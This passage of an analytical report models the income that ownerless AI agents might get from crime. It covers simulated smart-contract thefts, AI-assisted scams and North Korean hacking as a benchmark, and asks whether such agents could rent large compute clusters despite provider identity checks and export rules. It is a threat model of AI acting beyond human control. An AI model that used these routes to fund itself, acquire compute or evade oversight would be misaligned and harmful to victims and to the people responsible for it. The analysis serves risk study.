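The results show that models can find things of value to a criminal in places where criminals seldom look, but not that anyone would pay. Carlini and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the attacks were still too expensive to use widely. That obstacle is temporary. If the price of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, a search that cost $3,000 would cost about $230 a year later. It is harder to guess whether victims would pay. A person facing blackmail may refuse, and if such demands became common, more people would learn to ignore them. Every other attacker can also target each new group of victims, so that group can be exhausted too.

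### Simulated thefts of cryptocurrency

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and move cryptocurrency automatically. A flaw in one can let a stranger withdraw the money directly, so researchers can put a dollar value on the flaws an agent finds. In a 2025 project with Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran agents against copies of such contracts in a simulator, without touching real money.

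| Test | Contracts | Simulated takings |
|---|---|---|
| All known thefts, 2020 to 2025, ten models | 405, of which the models broke 207 | $550.1 million |
| Thefts after the models' training data ended | 34, of which three models broke 19 | $4.6 million |
| Recent contracts with no known flaw, two models | 2,849, with flaws found in two | $3,694 |

The $550 million is the least useful figure, because the models may have read about many of those thefts in training. The $4.6 million avoids most of that problem, but 92% of the money came from two flaws, and the other 17 average about $22,000 each. In both tests, thieves had already robbed every contract, so the sums show what agents might have taken before human thieves did. This is evidence about the capture share.

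Only the last test looked for new money. The agent running on GPT-5 found two flaws that could have been used to take a total of $3,694. Its API cost was $3,476, so the average profit would have been $109 per flaw. Other criminals could reach some of that money too, since a real attacker used one of the flaws to take about $1,000 four days later. Costs should fall as models improve, and choosing contracts better would save much of the expense. However, each agent started with a million simulated coins, so a real agent with little capital might not manage the same thefts.

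Xiao and colleagues also found that simulated takings from the 2025 contracts had doubled every 1.3 months over the previous year. Extending that rate for another year makes no sense, because the test used a fixed set of contracts and no agent can take more than those contracts hold. It would turn $4.6 million into about $2.8 billion, close to the $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency that thieves stole worldwide in 2025. The researchers expect the doubling to level off.

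### Scams that buy AI tools

The figure analysts are most likely to use for the growth factor comes from real crime. Burns Koven (2026), in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, told a US Senate committee what Chainalysis found when it compared scams that had paid Chinese-language AI suppliers in cryptocurrency with scams that had not. The suppliers sell face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language models.

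| | Linked to AI suppliers | No visible link | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average takings per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median takings per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers received per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

Burns Koven sees this as a sign that AI lets scammers handle more victims at once and makes the larger scams more persuasive. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* takes a similar view. But large, well-organised gangs can afford more tools of every kind, so they would be among the buyers of AI tools even if those tools didn't help them.

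The same testimony reports that, by Chainalysis' measure, scams that bought phishing kits were 688 times as effective in dollar terms as ordinary scams, and those that bought social-media accounts in bulk were 238 times as effective. A batch of accounts is very unlikely to multiply a gang's income 238-fold, so most of that difference must come from differences between the gangs that buy accounts and those that don't. The same is probably true of much of the 4.5-fold difference.

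An opposite error narrows the gap between the groups. Chainalysis can see only purchases made in cryptocurrency, so some of the gangs with "no visible link" must have used AI that they paid for by card or downloaded free. Following the same gangs before and after they first bought AI tools would give a much better estimate of the tools' effect.

Even if AI caused the whole difference, scammers' total takings may have risen less than 4.5-fold, because a gang with better tools may take victims from other gangs. The totals suggest that something like this happened. Chainalysis says that scammers received more than $12 billion in cryptocurrency in each of the past five years, and it expects the 2025 total to pass $17 billion. On those figures, the 2025 total is at most about 1.4 times that of the weakest year, while receipts from impersonation scams grew 15-fold in one year.

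An analyst who believes that agents would only outcompete other scammers for the same victims should raise the capture share but not the growth factor, because raising both would count the same advantage twice.

### Rivals, defenders and payers

Human criminals can use every open-weight model that an ownerless agent can use, and some can also get access to closed models. They can also open bank accounts, meet launderers and recruit friends. Better models would therefore raise total criminal income without increasing agents' share of it, unless working without a person were itself an advantage. It might be an advantage in crimes that need thousands of small, patient conversations, but human gangs can automate those too.

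Defenders also have AI, and they often get the strongest models first. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws by itself, and began Project Glasswing to repair important software before criminals had similar models. The project claims to have found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Epoch AI, which describes OpenAI's Daybreak as a similar effort. Open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cyber tasks, so defenders have some time to act on such findings. But developers still have to repair the flaws, and the lack of response from the browser-extension developers suggests that small programs will stay open to attack for longer.

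Victims, insurers and banks also change their behaviour. Companies now more often restore their files from backups instead of paying ransoms. Insurers can require better security before they sell a policy, or stop covering ransoms, and banks can delay unusual transfers. These changes take months or years, so income from a new kind of crime may be high at first and then fall.

### What the incident polls could miss

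Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed American adults in June 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, and again in September. They found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident.

How much this rules out depends on the size of the polls. Epoch AI (2026) had 2,021 respondents in a related poll in March, and Ipsos (2026) had 1,747 in July. With about 1,900 people in each of two polls, the smallest change that falls outside a 90% margin of error is:

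1.645 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ 1,900)

where p is the share of people who report an incident.

| Share reporting an incident at first | Smallest clear change | As a share of the starting level |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.3 percentage points | 9% |
| 5% | 1.2 percentage points | 23% |
| 1% | 0.5 percentage points | 53% |

The first row fits a broad question like the one in the survey reported by Security Today's *Americans Overconfident Despite Rising Cyber Risks* (2026), which found that one in four Americans had fallen victim to a scam within a year. The last row fits bank and card fraud, which cost about 1.08% of adults money in Breen, Herley and Redmiles' survey. If that share rose by half a percentage point, there would be 1.4 million more victims. At that survey's average loss of $3,546, they would lose $5 billion a year, and the polls could easily miss the increase. The real margins are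 somewhat wider than the table's, because pollsters give some answers more weight than others. About half the time, polls would miss even a true change as large as the table's figures.

The timing of the polls also limits what they can show. If people report incidents from the past year, the June and September polls cover nine of the same months. If incidents became a third more frequent right after the June poll, a 25% share of people reporting them would rise by only about two points by September, which is just too little to detect. Open-weight models as good as Fable 5 would arrive several months after it, so the September poll was also too early to show their effect.

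The polls' main limitation is that they count people rather than money, so they can't detect a few more very large losses. They also don't cover ransomware payments by companies, invoice fraud against businesses or thefts from exchanges. Still, their results suggest that a sudden surge in crime against ordinary Americans is unlikely.

The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Cybercrime victimization climbs to record high* seems to show the opposite, with a record 44% of survey respondents reporting cybercrime in 2025. But the survey ended before the period that the polls cover and asked about a wider range of harms, including cyberbullying, so both results could be correct.

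### Values for the growth factor and the capture share

The table uses the totals that exclude payment fraud. The middle total, $40 billion, is roughly the geometric mean of the low and high totals, which suits a range this wide.

| Per year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present total | $17 billion | $40 billion | $102 billion |
| Growth factor | 0.7 | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| Capture share | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
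| Agents' gross takings | $12 million | $520 million | $46 billion |

A growth factor of 0.7 assumes that exhausted victims and better defences reduce criminal income by more than AI increases it. FinCEN's count of payments in one type of crime, ransomware, fell by about that much (a third) from 2023 to 2024. The middle factor assumes one more year of growth like that of 2025, when losses reported to the FBI rose by about a quarter and those from investment scams by about a third. AI may have caused little of that growth. The high factor is Chainalysis' 4.5, applied to all crime on the assumption that it is entirely the effect of AI. Combined with the high total, it gives $459 billion a year. This is nearly as much as Lukosiute and colleagues' estimate of all the damage from cybercrime, including what companies spend on defence, so it is best used as an outer limit.

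There is much less evidence for the capture share, because nobody has documented an ownerless agent with a steady criminal income. The low case is less than twice the yearly rate at which LockBit's affiliates collected money in the months covered by the leak. In the middle case, agents would have to collect three times what Conti did in 2021. With the middle total and growth factor, a 10% share would be $5.2 billion, more than all the cryptocurrency stolen in 2025. The share could also be zero, if human criminals with the same models leave agents nothing worth taking.

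Better evidence on the capture share would help most. With the other inputs held at their middle values, changing the capture share moves the result between $52 million and $5.2 billion. Changing only the present total moves it between about $220 million and $1.3 billion, and changing only the growth factor moves it between $280 million and $1.8 billion.

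## Checking the estimate against North Korea

An analyst has to check the middle estimate of $520 million a year against the income of human criminals in a similar position, because there is no criminal income from ownerless agents to compare it with.

North Korea is the closest match. UN resolutions require other countries to freeze the assets of the bodies that run its weapons programmes, and the country has little lawful access to foreign banks. It turned to stealing cryptocurrency around 2017, as sanctions tightened, and it spends much of the proceeds on nuclear weapons and missiles. Ransomware gangs have also made a lot of money, but they haven't tried to pay for a long technical programme that powerful governments want to stop.

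### What North Korea steals

The best itemised record of North Korean thefts is in the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). Eleven governments, including those of the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up this team to track sanctions violations. The report lists 31 thefts in 2024 and nine from January to September 2025. It leaves out any that the governments couldn't confidently attribute to North Korea, so its totals are somewhat low.

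The first two rows below are the team's. The third is Chainalysis' count, as reported in Dawn's *North Korea leads global crypto hacks with $2bn in 2025* (2025). The last is from *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, by the tracing firm TRM Labs.

| Period | Total stolen | Largest theft | Its share | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.19 billion | DMM Bitcoin, $308 million | 26% | $884 million |
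| January to September 2025 | $1.65 billion | Bybit, $1.46 billion | 89% | $186 million |
| January to early December 2025 | $2.02 billion | Bybit, $1.46 billion | 72% | $560 million |
| January to October 2026 | $7.4 billion | Binance, $6.36 billion | 86% | $1.0 billion |

Other counts for 2025 are close to Chainalysis's. The State Department said that North Korea stole another $400 million in the three months after the team's report, for a total of more than $2 billion (Global Sanctions, *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report*, 2026). An industry study, the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*, gives $2.06 billion. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Chainalysis supplied data for the team's report and every count includes the same theft from Bybit.

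In February 2025, North Korean hackers robbed Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. Without that theft, North Korea would have stolen less in 2025 than in 2024. From March to September 2025, it stole only about $90 million. Even in 2024, three thefts brought in 70% of the money. The median theft that year was $5 million, and the average was $38 million.

North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts looked ordinary in 2026 until late October. Money.pl's *Korea Północna poluje na krypto. Skradziono setki milionów* (2026) reports that TRM Labs counted $643 million in North Korean thefts in the first half of the year, about two-thirds of all the cryptocurrency stolen worldwide. On 29 October, hackers took $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange, most of it in about 20 minutes. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI and the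 US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor. North Korea denies the accusation.

The Binance theft makes the earlier table of gross takings out of date. TRM Labs attributes 85% of the value stolen in 2026 to North Korea, which implies a world total of about $8.7 billion by the end of October. That is more than double the high figure in the table. Using that total would raise the sums without payment fraud from $17 billion to $22 billion at the low end and from $102 billion to $107 billion at the high end.

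### What its remote workers earn

North Korea also has programmers take remote jobs under false identities, working either abroad or from home. Financial News' *North Korea Is the King of Cryptocurrency Hacking* (2026) notes that TRM Labs' half-year count excludes both these workers' pay and income from phishing and scams, so an analyst has to add them separately.

The usual estimate, from the UN Panel of Experts that monitored the sanctions until 2024, is $250 million to $600 million a year. The panel's figures of about 3,000 workers abroad and 1,000 at home imply $63,000 to $150,000 per worker. According to a 2022 US government advisory, some individuals earn more than $300,000 a year, but those cases are exceptional. If all 4,000 workers earned $300,000, the total would be $1.2 billion, twice the top of the panel's range.

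The size of the workforce is uncertain too. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team estimates that 1,000 to 1,500 workers are in China and says they are the overwhelming majority. If the whole workforce were 1,500, the panel's range would imply an average of $167,000 to $400,000 per worker. That is hard to believe, so either many more people work from North Korea or the true income is near the low end.

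DL News reports that people who lend North Korean workers a verified account or an identity keep 20% of the workers' pay. If every worker needed such a helper, $200 million to $480 million would remain. A few workers also steal from their employers. They carried out nine of the 31 thefts in 2024, but these brought in only $23 million, which the theft total already includes.

The panel's range is 40 to 100 times the $6.1 million estimated earlier for agents' freelance work in the middle case. Much of the difference comes from salaried remote jobs, which pay every month and are not included in the $5.1 billion that clients spend on Upwork and Fiverr. If agents could hold such jobs under false identities, the earlier estimate would be too low. To do so, they would need human helpers, as North Korea does, and would have to pass for employees in meetings for months at a time.

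### How much it can spend

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team reports that North Korea had converted all the money it stole from Bybit into ordinary currency by September 2025, about seven months after the theft. The team doesn't say how much North Korea received.

After the Binance theft, issuers of dollar-linked coins and others froze a large part of the money. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) puts the amount frozen, seized or returned by 23 November at more than $2.9 billion, or 46% of the total. *Binance-Hack* (2026) reports that the tracing firm Elliptic found another $2.35 billion still in the hackers' wallets on 20 November. That leaves about $1.1 billion that the hackers had moved elsewhere, and Elliptic saw little sign that they had exchanged any of it for ordinary money.

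The earlier worked example assumed that criminals lose between 2% and 20% of their money to seizures, freezes and theft. Binance shows that the loss on a very large theft can be more than 40%. The loss depends heavily on the type of coin. TRM Labs says the money the hackers still hold is in coins that no company issues, so no company can freeze them.

The Straits Times' *North Korea’s hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills* subtracts the frozen money to get a net $3.6 billion. But the hackers still have to pay brokers, mostly in China, to launder the rest. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team doesn't say how much the brokers charge, so the calculation below uses the discounts assumed earlier.

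| Case | Left after freezes | Discount | Spendable | Share of the theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bybit | $1.46 billion | 15% | $1.24 billion | 85% |
| Binance, if all the rest is cashed out | $3.46 billion | 15% | $2.94 billion | 46% |
| The same with expensive brokers | $3.46 billion | 30% | $2.42 billion | 38% |
| Binance, if the $2.35 billion stays stuck | $1.1 billion | 15% | $0.94 billion | 15% |

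Cashing out also takes time. North Korea converted at least $200 million of the Bybit money a month. At that rate, it would need about 17 months to convert the remaining $3.46 billion from Binance, and the coins could lose value in the meantime.

Some thieves fail to launder the money at all. In 2024, North Korean workers who had joined the developers of an online game called Munchables drained its funds, but they couldn't move the coins quickly and the money went back to the developers. According to Chainalysis' analysis for the team's report, the workers knew much more about programming than about laundering.

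### Where the funding percentages come from

Officials and journalists often say that cybercrime supplies a third or a half of North Korea's foreign currency, or 40% of the money for its weapons. These are different claims, and only one comes with any explanation of how it was calculated.

| Claim | Who made it | Published method |
|---|---|---|
| About a third of foreign-currency revenue in 2024 | Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team | Value of thefts on the day, before laundering losses |
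| About half of foreign-currency income | A government, quoted by the UN Panel of Experts in March 2024 | None |
| 40% of the funding for weapons of mass destruction | A government, quoted in the same UN report | None |
| Up to a third of the missile programme's funds | Anne Neuberger, a White House official, in 2022 | None |
| About half of the missile programme | Neuberger in 2023 | None |

The Straits Times now writes that TraderTraitor's thefts could be funding nearly half of the weapons programmes, and gives no source for that figure.

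If $1.19 billion was a third of foreign-currency revenue, as the team claims, the total was about $3.6 billion. The Korea Times' *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (2026) gives an estimate of $22 billion for North Korea's earnings since 2022 from supporting Russia's war in Ukraine. Spread evenly from January 2022 to October 2026, that is about $4.6 billion a year, more than the implied total from all sources. This rough comparison suggests that either the $22 billion estimate is too high, perhaps because it counts goods as well as money, or thefts supplied well under a third of revenue.

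The UN's "half" and the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's "third" can both be right. The team says that thefts grew by about 50% from 2023 to 2024, which puts the 2023 total at roughly $790 million, but that their share of North Korea's foreign currency fell because weapons sales to Russia grew even faster. In addition, the UN's figure covers cybercrime more broadly, while the team's covers only cryptocurrency thefts.

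The 40% figure for weapons is the hardest to defend. Nobody outside the government can see which income it spends on missiles, and it can replace stolen money in any budget with income from coal or weapons sales. If all $790 million stolen in 2023 went to the weapons programmes and covered 40% of their cost, they would have cost about $2 billion that year.

### What the weapons programmes cost

Published estimates of the cost are rough, but most are in the hundreds of millions of dollars a year or the low billions. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) estimated that North Korea spent $856 million on nuclear weapons in 2023, by assuming that they took a certain share of its estimated military budget. The Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, in South Korea, estimated that the 33 missiles North Korea launched in the first half of 2022 cost $400 million to $650 million.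 At that rate, a full year of launches would cost $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion.

The two figures add up to $1.7 billion to $2.2 billion a year. This total is too high if ICAN's figure already includes some of the missiles, but it is consistent with the $2 billion implied by the 40% claim. The claim is therefore plausible if North Korea lost little in laundering and spent nearly all the stolen money on weapons.

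The stolen money matters more than its share of the total cost suggests. North Korea can order its citizens to work and owns the land and factories, so it pays for these in its own currency or not at all. It needs foreign currency mainly for imports. If imports made up half of a $2 billion programme (an invented figure), the $790 million would be 40% of the total cost but 79% of the import bill.

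The team found North Korean officials using dollar-linked cryptocurrency in deals for military equipment and raw materials such as copper, which is used in munitions. Some important inputs have no dollar price. Security Council Report's *November 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) quotes a South Korean official as saying that Russian technology may have contributed to North Korea's newest intercontinental missile. North Korea's hackers also steal designs from defence companies.

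North Korea's nuclear programme began decades before the thefts. The stolen money, about $1 billion a year, filled a gap, and the state supplied most of the rest of what the programme needed. It would therefore be misleading to say that North Korea built nuclear weapons with stolen money.

### What doesn't carry over to AI agents

North Korea's hackers work from a country where foreign police can't arrest them, and the state supports them through years with few large thefts. An ownerless agent that earned as little as North Korea did between the Bybit theft and the end of September 2025 would have to run on its savings, and anyone who found its servers could switch them off. One North Korean group, Andariel, comes closer to funding itself, since it uses ransomware income to pay for servers and other running costs.

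The state also protects the people who convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Governments in the monitoring team gave China the names, photographs and account numbers of traders who had helped North Korea, and China did not indicate that it had taken any action. The team found that North Korea had used at least 15 Chinese banks to launder money. Agents would have no diplomats, government-backed front companies or neighbouring country with a reason to ignore their laundering.

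North Korea also has the advantage of training. The Korea Times reports that it puts talented students through special programmes lasting three to five years. Its hackers can also spend months winning one employee's trust. In several of the largest thefts, they first broke into one of the exchange's suppliers, and this required detailed knowledge of how these businesses work.

Skill is the one North Korean advantage that agents might reproduce cheaply. Experts quoted by The Straits Times think TraderTraitor may have only a dozen or so members. Yet the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team attributes $2.58 billion in thefts to the group between January 2024 and September 2025, or 91% of the North Korean total. If an agent ever became that skilled, its operators could run as many copies as they could buy chips for, whereas North Korea needs years to train another dozen people. But few exchanges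 hold billions of dollars, and the copies would compete for them with each other and with TraderTraitor. The group also has access to AI, through accounts with ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek.

Agents' purchases would also be simpler. North Korea has to smuggle in parts and materials, then build and test weapons that no one will sell it. Agents could rent computing power and use it the same day, without a factory or staff, if someone would rent it to them. But they would have to pay the market price for all of it, with no state to supply any.

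### The sums one actor can sustain

The totals above add up to $10.6 billion from January 2024 to October 2026, or about $3.7 billion a year. Bybit and Binance account for $7.8 billion of it. Excluding them, North Korea stole about $1 billion a year, which is a better guide to what it can count on. If it keeps between 46% and 85% of that, as in the middle cases for Binance and Bybit, it can spend about $460 million to $850 million a year. Remote workers' income would raise this to between $0.7 billion and $1.3 billion a year, before deducting their living costs.

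A newcomer should expect less. TRM Labs counts $12.8 billion in North Korean thefts since 2017. Excluding 2026, the thefts total $5.4 billion over nine years and averaged $600 million a year, including Bybit.

One well-organised group has therefore repeatedly collected as much as the middle estimate of $520 million for agents. But that estimate covers all ownerless agents together, and they would have to do nearly as well as a state with thousands of hackers did in its first nine years. The high estimate of $46 billion is unprecedented, at six times what North Korea stole in its record year and about 12 times its average since 2024.

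North Korea's thefts also help check the capture share, the portion of criminal income that agents are assumed to take. In 2025 they were about 5% of the $40 billion middle estimate for all the crimes counted earlier. In 2026 they were about 16% of a total enlarged by the Binance theft. The middle assumption of 1% is well below both shares. Under the high assumption of 10%, agents would have to take twice North Korea's 2025 share every year, without depending on one enormous theft.

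## Testing whether money turns into computing power

Dividing a budget by an hourly price assumes that the buyer can rent chips in the arrangement it needs. At $2.35 an hour, $21 million buys 9.1 million H100-hours, the estimated amount used in DeepSeek V4 Pro's final training run. The calculation gives the same result whether the hours come from 4,200 linked chips over 90 days or from 527 separate eight-chip servers in different cities. The separate servers could run many copies of an agent, but the slow links between them would make them nearly useless for training a large model.

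Agents that only need to run more copies of themselves can rent one server at a time, but a training run needs all its chips together until it ends. If the provider ends the lease on day 60, the agents have a partly trained model and must find another cluster to finish training it.

Small clusters are too slow to substitute for large ones. Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 Cluster Demand Emerges, Whole-machine Warranty Premium* describes a Chinese company that wanted 128 linked H200s to train a model of 300 billion parameters. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so V4 Pro's training run would take eight years on a cluster of that size. The company specified the network cards and power supplies but gave no price, which suggests that it cared more about reliability than about the hourly rate.

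### The rental market in 2026

SemiAnalysis divides the market by length of lease.

| Lease | What it covers | Usual terms |
|---|---|---|
| Under three months | Mostly leftover capacity | Posted price |
| Three months to about three years | Smaller AI companies, and overflow from large ones | Negotiated in private; most large providers want at least a year |
| Four to five years | Leading laboratories | Clusters of 24,000 to 48,000 GB300s or more, with over 20% sometimes paid in advance |

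Short-term GPU leases became scarce in early 2026. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 linked H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had nothing left, and most had no chips of that generation coming off contract. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Existing tenants were renewing H100 contracts at the rates agreed two or three years earlier, some for four more years. Some of the largest specialist providers stopped renting out single servers, the smallest unit an agent would want to rent.

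Rents kept rising into the autumn. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports increases between January and late October of 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. udn's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) reports that another data firm found a much smaller rise for the B200, from just under $5 an hour in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 in August. The two firms probably track different kinds of sale, since otherwise the B200's price must have nearly doubled in under three months. An analyst therefore shouldn't join their figures into one series.

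The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price for a B200 to $8.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. That is 2.3 times the index price used earlier for running copies. The posted price doesn't show that Nebius had any B200s available to rent. In October, a buyer in Beijing looking to rent 16 to 32 H100 servers bid slightly more than the highest rents quoted in other regions, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000*.

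Minimum lease terms can raise the cost of a training run more than the hourly price does. Suppose the agents find 4,200 linked H100s at $2.35 an hour, but the provider requires a one-year lease. The lease costs $87 million, four times the price of the 90 days they need. Paying a quarter of that in advance would take $22 million, which is more than the formula's estimate for the whole run. The agents would need to have this money, though it wouldn't necessarily be wasted, because they could run copies of themselves on the cluster for the other nine months.

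Large clusters can also cost more per chip. According to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 GB200s and GB300s. That is about $11 an hour per chip, roughly twice the short-term rental price. Bulk buyers normally get a discount, but here the buyer pays extra for security and for having so many chips together.

### How many chips a newcomer could rent

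Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Anthropic probably over 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. The five best-equipped developers, which also include the AI laboratories at Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the capacity that was running.

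The other half cannot be treated as available, because it includes chips used to select which posts and advertisements people see, smaller AI developers' chips, and cloud capacity already leased to other customers. Nobody publishes a count of unrented chips, so the table's figure is calculated from Epoch's total and two assumptions: the share of running chips that providers rent out for under three months at a time, and the share of those short-term chips that are free at a given moment.

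| End of 2025, H100-equivalents | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running worldwide | 12 million | 14 million | 16 million |
| Rented out on short terms | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Free at a given moment | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Open to a newcomer | 2,400 | 35,000 | 160,000 |
| Compared with OpenAI's chips | 0.1% | 2% | 9% |

The low case best matches spring 2026. The middle case is 0.25% of the world's running chips, which is too few to run the million copies of V4 Pro priced earlier. Those would need about 41,000 B200s, or 100,000 H100-equivalents.

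The 35,000 free chips would be spread across many places. If 50 providers had equal shares, each would have 700, a sixth of the number needed for a 90-day run of V4 Pro's size.

A buyer who can wait has better prospects, because the stock of AI chips is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that computing capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year. Growth at that rate would add 19 to 26 million running H100-equivalents to the totals for the end of 2025, and a buyer who got 0.1% of them would have at least 19,000. But the leading laboratories are growing faster than the market, and they reserve capacity long before it becomes available.

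Very large clusters can be rented. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic was a well-known company with annualised revenue of at least $30 billion, and it negotiated directly with xAI.

### What providers check

The checks generally get stricter as the order gets larger. A small cloud account usually requires contact details and a working payment method. Large cloud providers commonly give new accounts access to few AI chips or none, and review requests for more. A lease on a cluster is a contract between companies, so the provider has reason to find out who owns the customer, what it does and whether it can pay for the full term. These checks are meant to catch stolen payment cards, customers who disappear without paying, and people or companies under sanctions.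 They sometimes fail, as when Charles Parks defrauded two cloud companies over eight months.

A rule proposed by the US Commerce Department in January 2024 would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer's transaction that could result in the training of a large AI model with potential for malicious use (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024). The department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), compared the checks with those in other industries and said they address risks including fraud, theft and the financing or support of terrorism.

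The records would have included names, addresses, card numbers, cryptocurrency wallet addresses, and the time and internet address of every login, according to *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* by CDT, a digital rights group. CDT objected that providers would also have to make Americans prove with documents that they weren't foreign, and that the compulsory reports conflicted with an existing privacy law.

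The proposal apparently went no further. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The proposal rested on two presidential orders, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. President Trump revoked one of them, on AI safety, in January 2025.

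A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. American export controls had long covered shipments of advanced chips but not renting chips abroad. The department set out that position in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is 12 million on the department's scale of chip performance, or about 760 H100s, which score about 15,800 each.

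If a data centre won't identify its customers, the chip supplier must presume that it serves prohibited ones, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Operators may also have to identify their customers' customers, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out. Data centres that already serve restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

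The rule targets Chinese companies, and an ownerless agent isn't based in any country. The rule could still make it harder for an agent to get a large cluster, because a data centre that has to establish where each big customer's ultimate parent is based couldn't do so for a customer with no owner. A few rented servers, however, are far below the rule's threshold.

The rule's effect is limited because it covers chips abroad, while Epoch AI finds that 72% of the AI computing power shipped since 2022 has ended up in the United States, where the abandoned proposal would have applied. Its legal basis is also open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had asked Congress for a law giving it this power, and Congress hasn't passed one.

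### What smugglers have obtained

Chinese purchases of smuggled chips show how much computing power people can obtain when the law forbids the sale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that these buyers had obtained 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly as much as xAI had.

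Epoch blended two estimates. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or are missing. Epoch reduced this figure to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to 530,000 on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered. The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers, which gives 700,000.

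The detection rate is the weakest input. Epoch puts it between 10% and 80%, a range that changes the first estimate eightfold. The second estimate depends on dealers' claims to journalists, with a range of 204 to 12,000 chips a year per dealer. The analyst Aqib Zakaria's earlier estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents is similar, but it gives little independent support because he and Epoch both built on the same 2024 study.

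Trade records provide a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with exporters hiding shipments from Malaysian customs, but mistakes in classifying goods or recording their origin can also create such gaps. In the largest criminal case, $2.5 billion of servers held about 141,000 H100-equivalents, so at the same price $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000. These chips shouldn't be added to the 660,000, which is already meant to cover all routes.

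Two cases account for 89% of the computing power in Epoch's list, whose smallest case involves a student with six chips. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, though the indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth reached China. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres reportedly held about 50,000 fewer chips than it had imported.

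Typical lots were much smaller than a large training cluster. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found that listings by Chinese server sellers had about 1,200 chips in stock on average, though it warns that the data are probably unreliable. Large orders also attract attention. One broker's $120 million order for 2,400 chips triggered an on-site inspection by Nvidia. Smuggled chips also cost up to 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

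The 660,000 figure is a poor guide to what ownerless agents could get. It covers many buyers over two years, all of them companies that could sign contracts, receive crates and install servers in their own data centres. Agents would need people to do this, and those people would then control the machines. Reselling the chips is legal inside China, so dealers could advertise openly. Once a buyer had the chips, the seller could no longer switch them off.

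Renting chips is easier in one respect, because they don't have to cross a border. But they stay with a provider that can cut off the customer at any time.

### A discount on purchasing power

Each share below is a judgement of how much usable computing power a budget would buy, as a fraction of the amount found by dividing the whole budget by the current rental price.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
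| Scattered copies | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| One large cluster | 0% | 10% | 40% |

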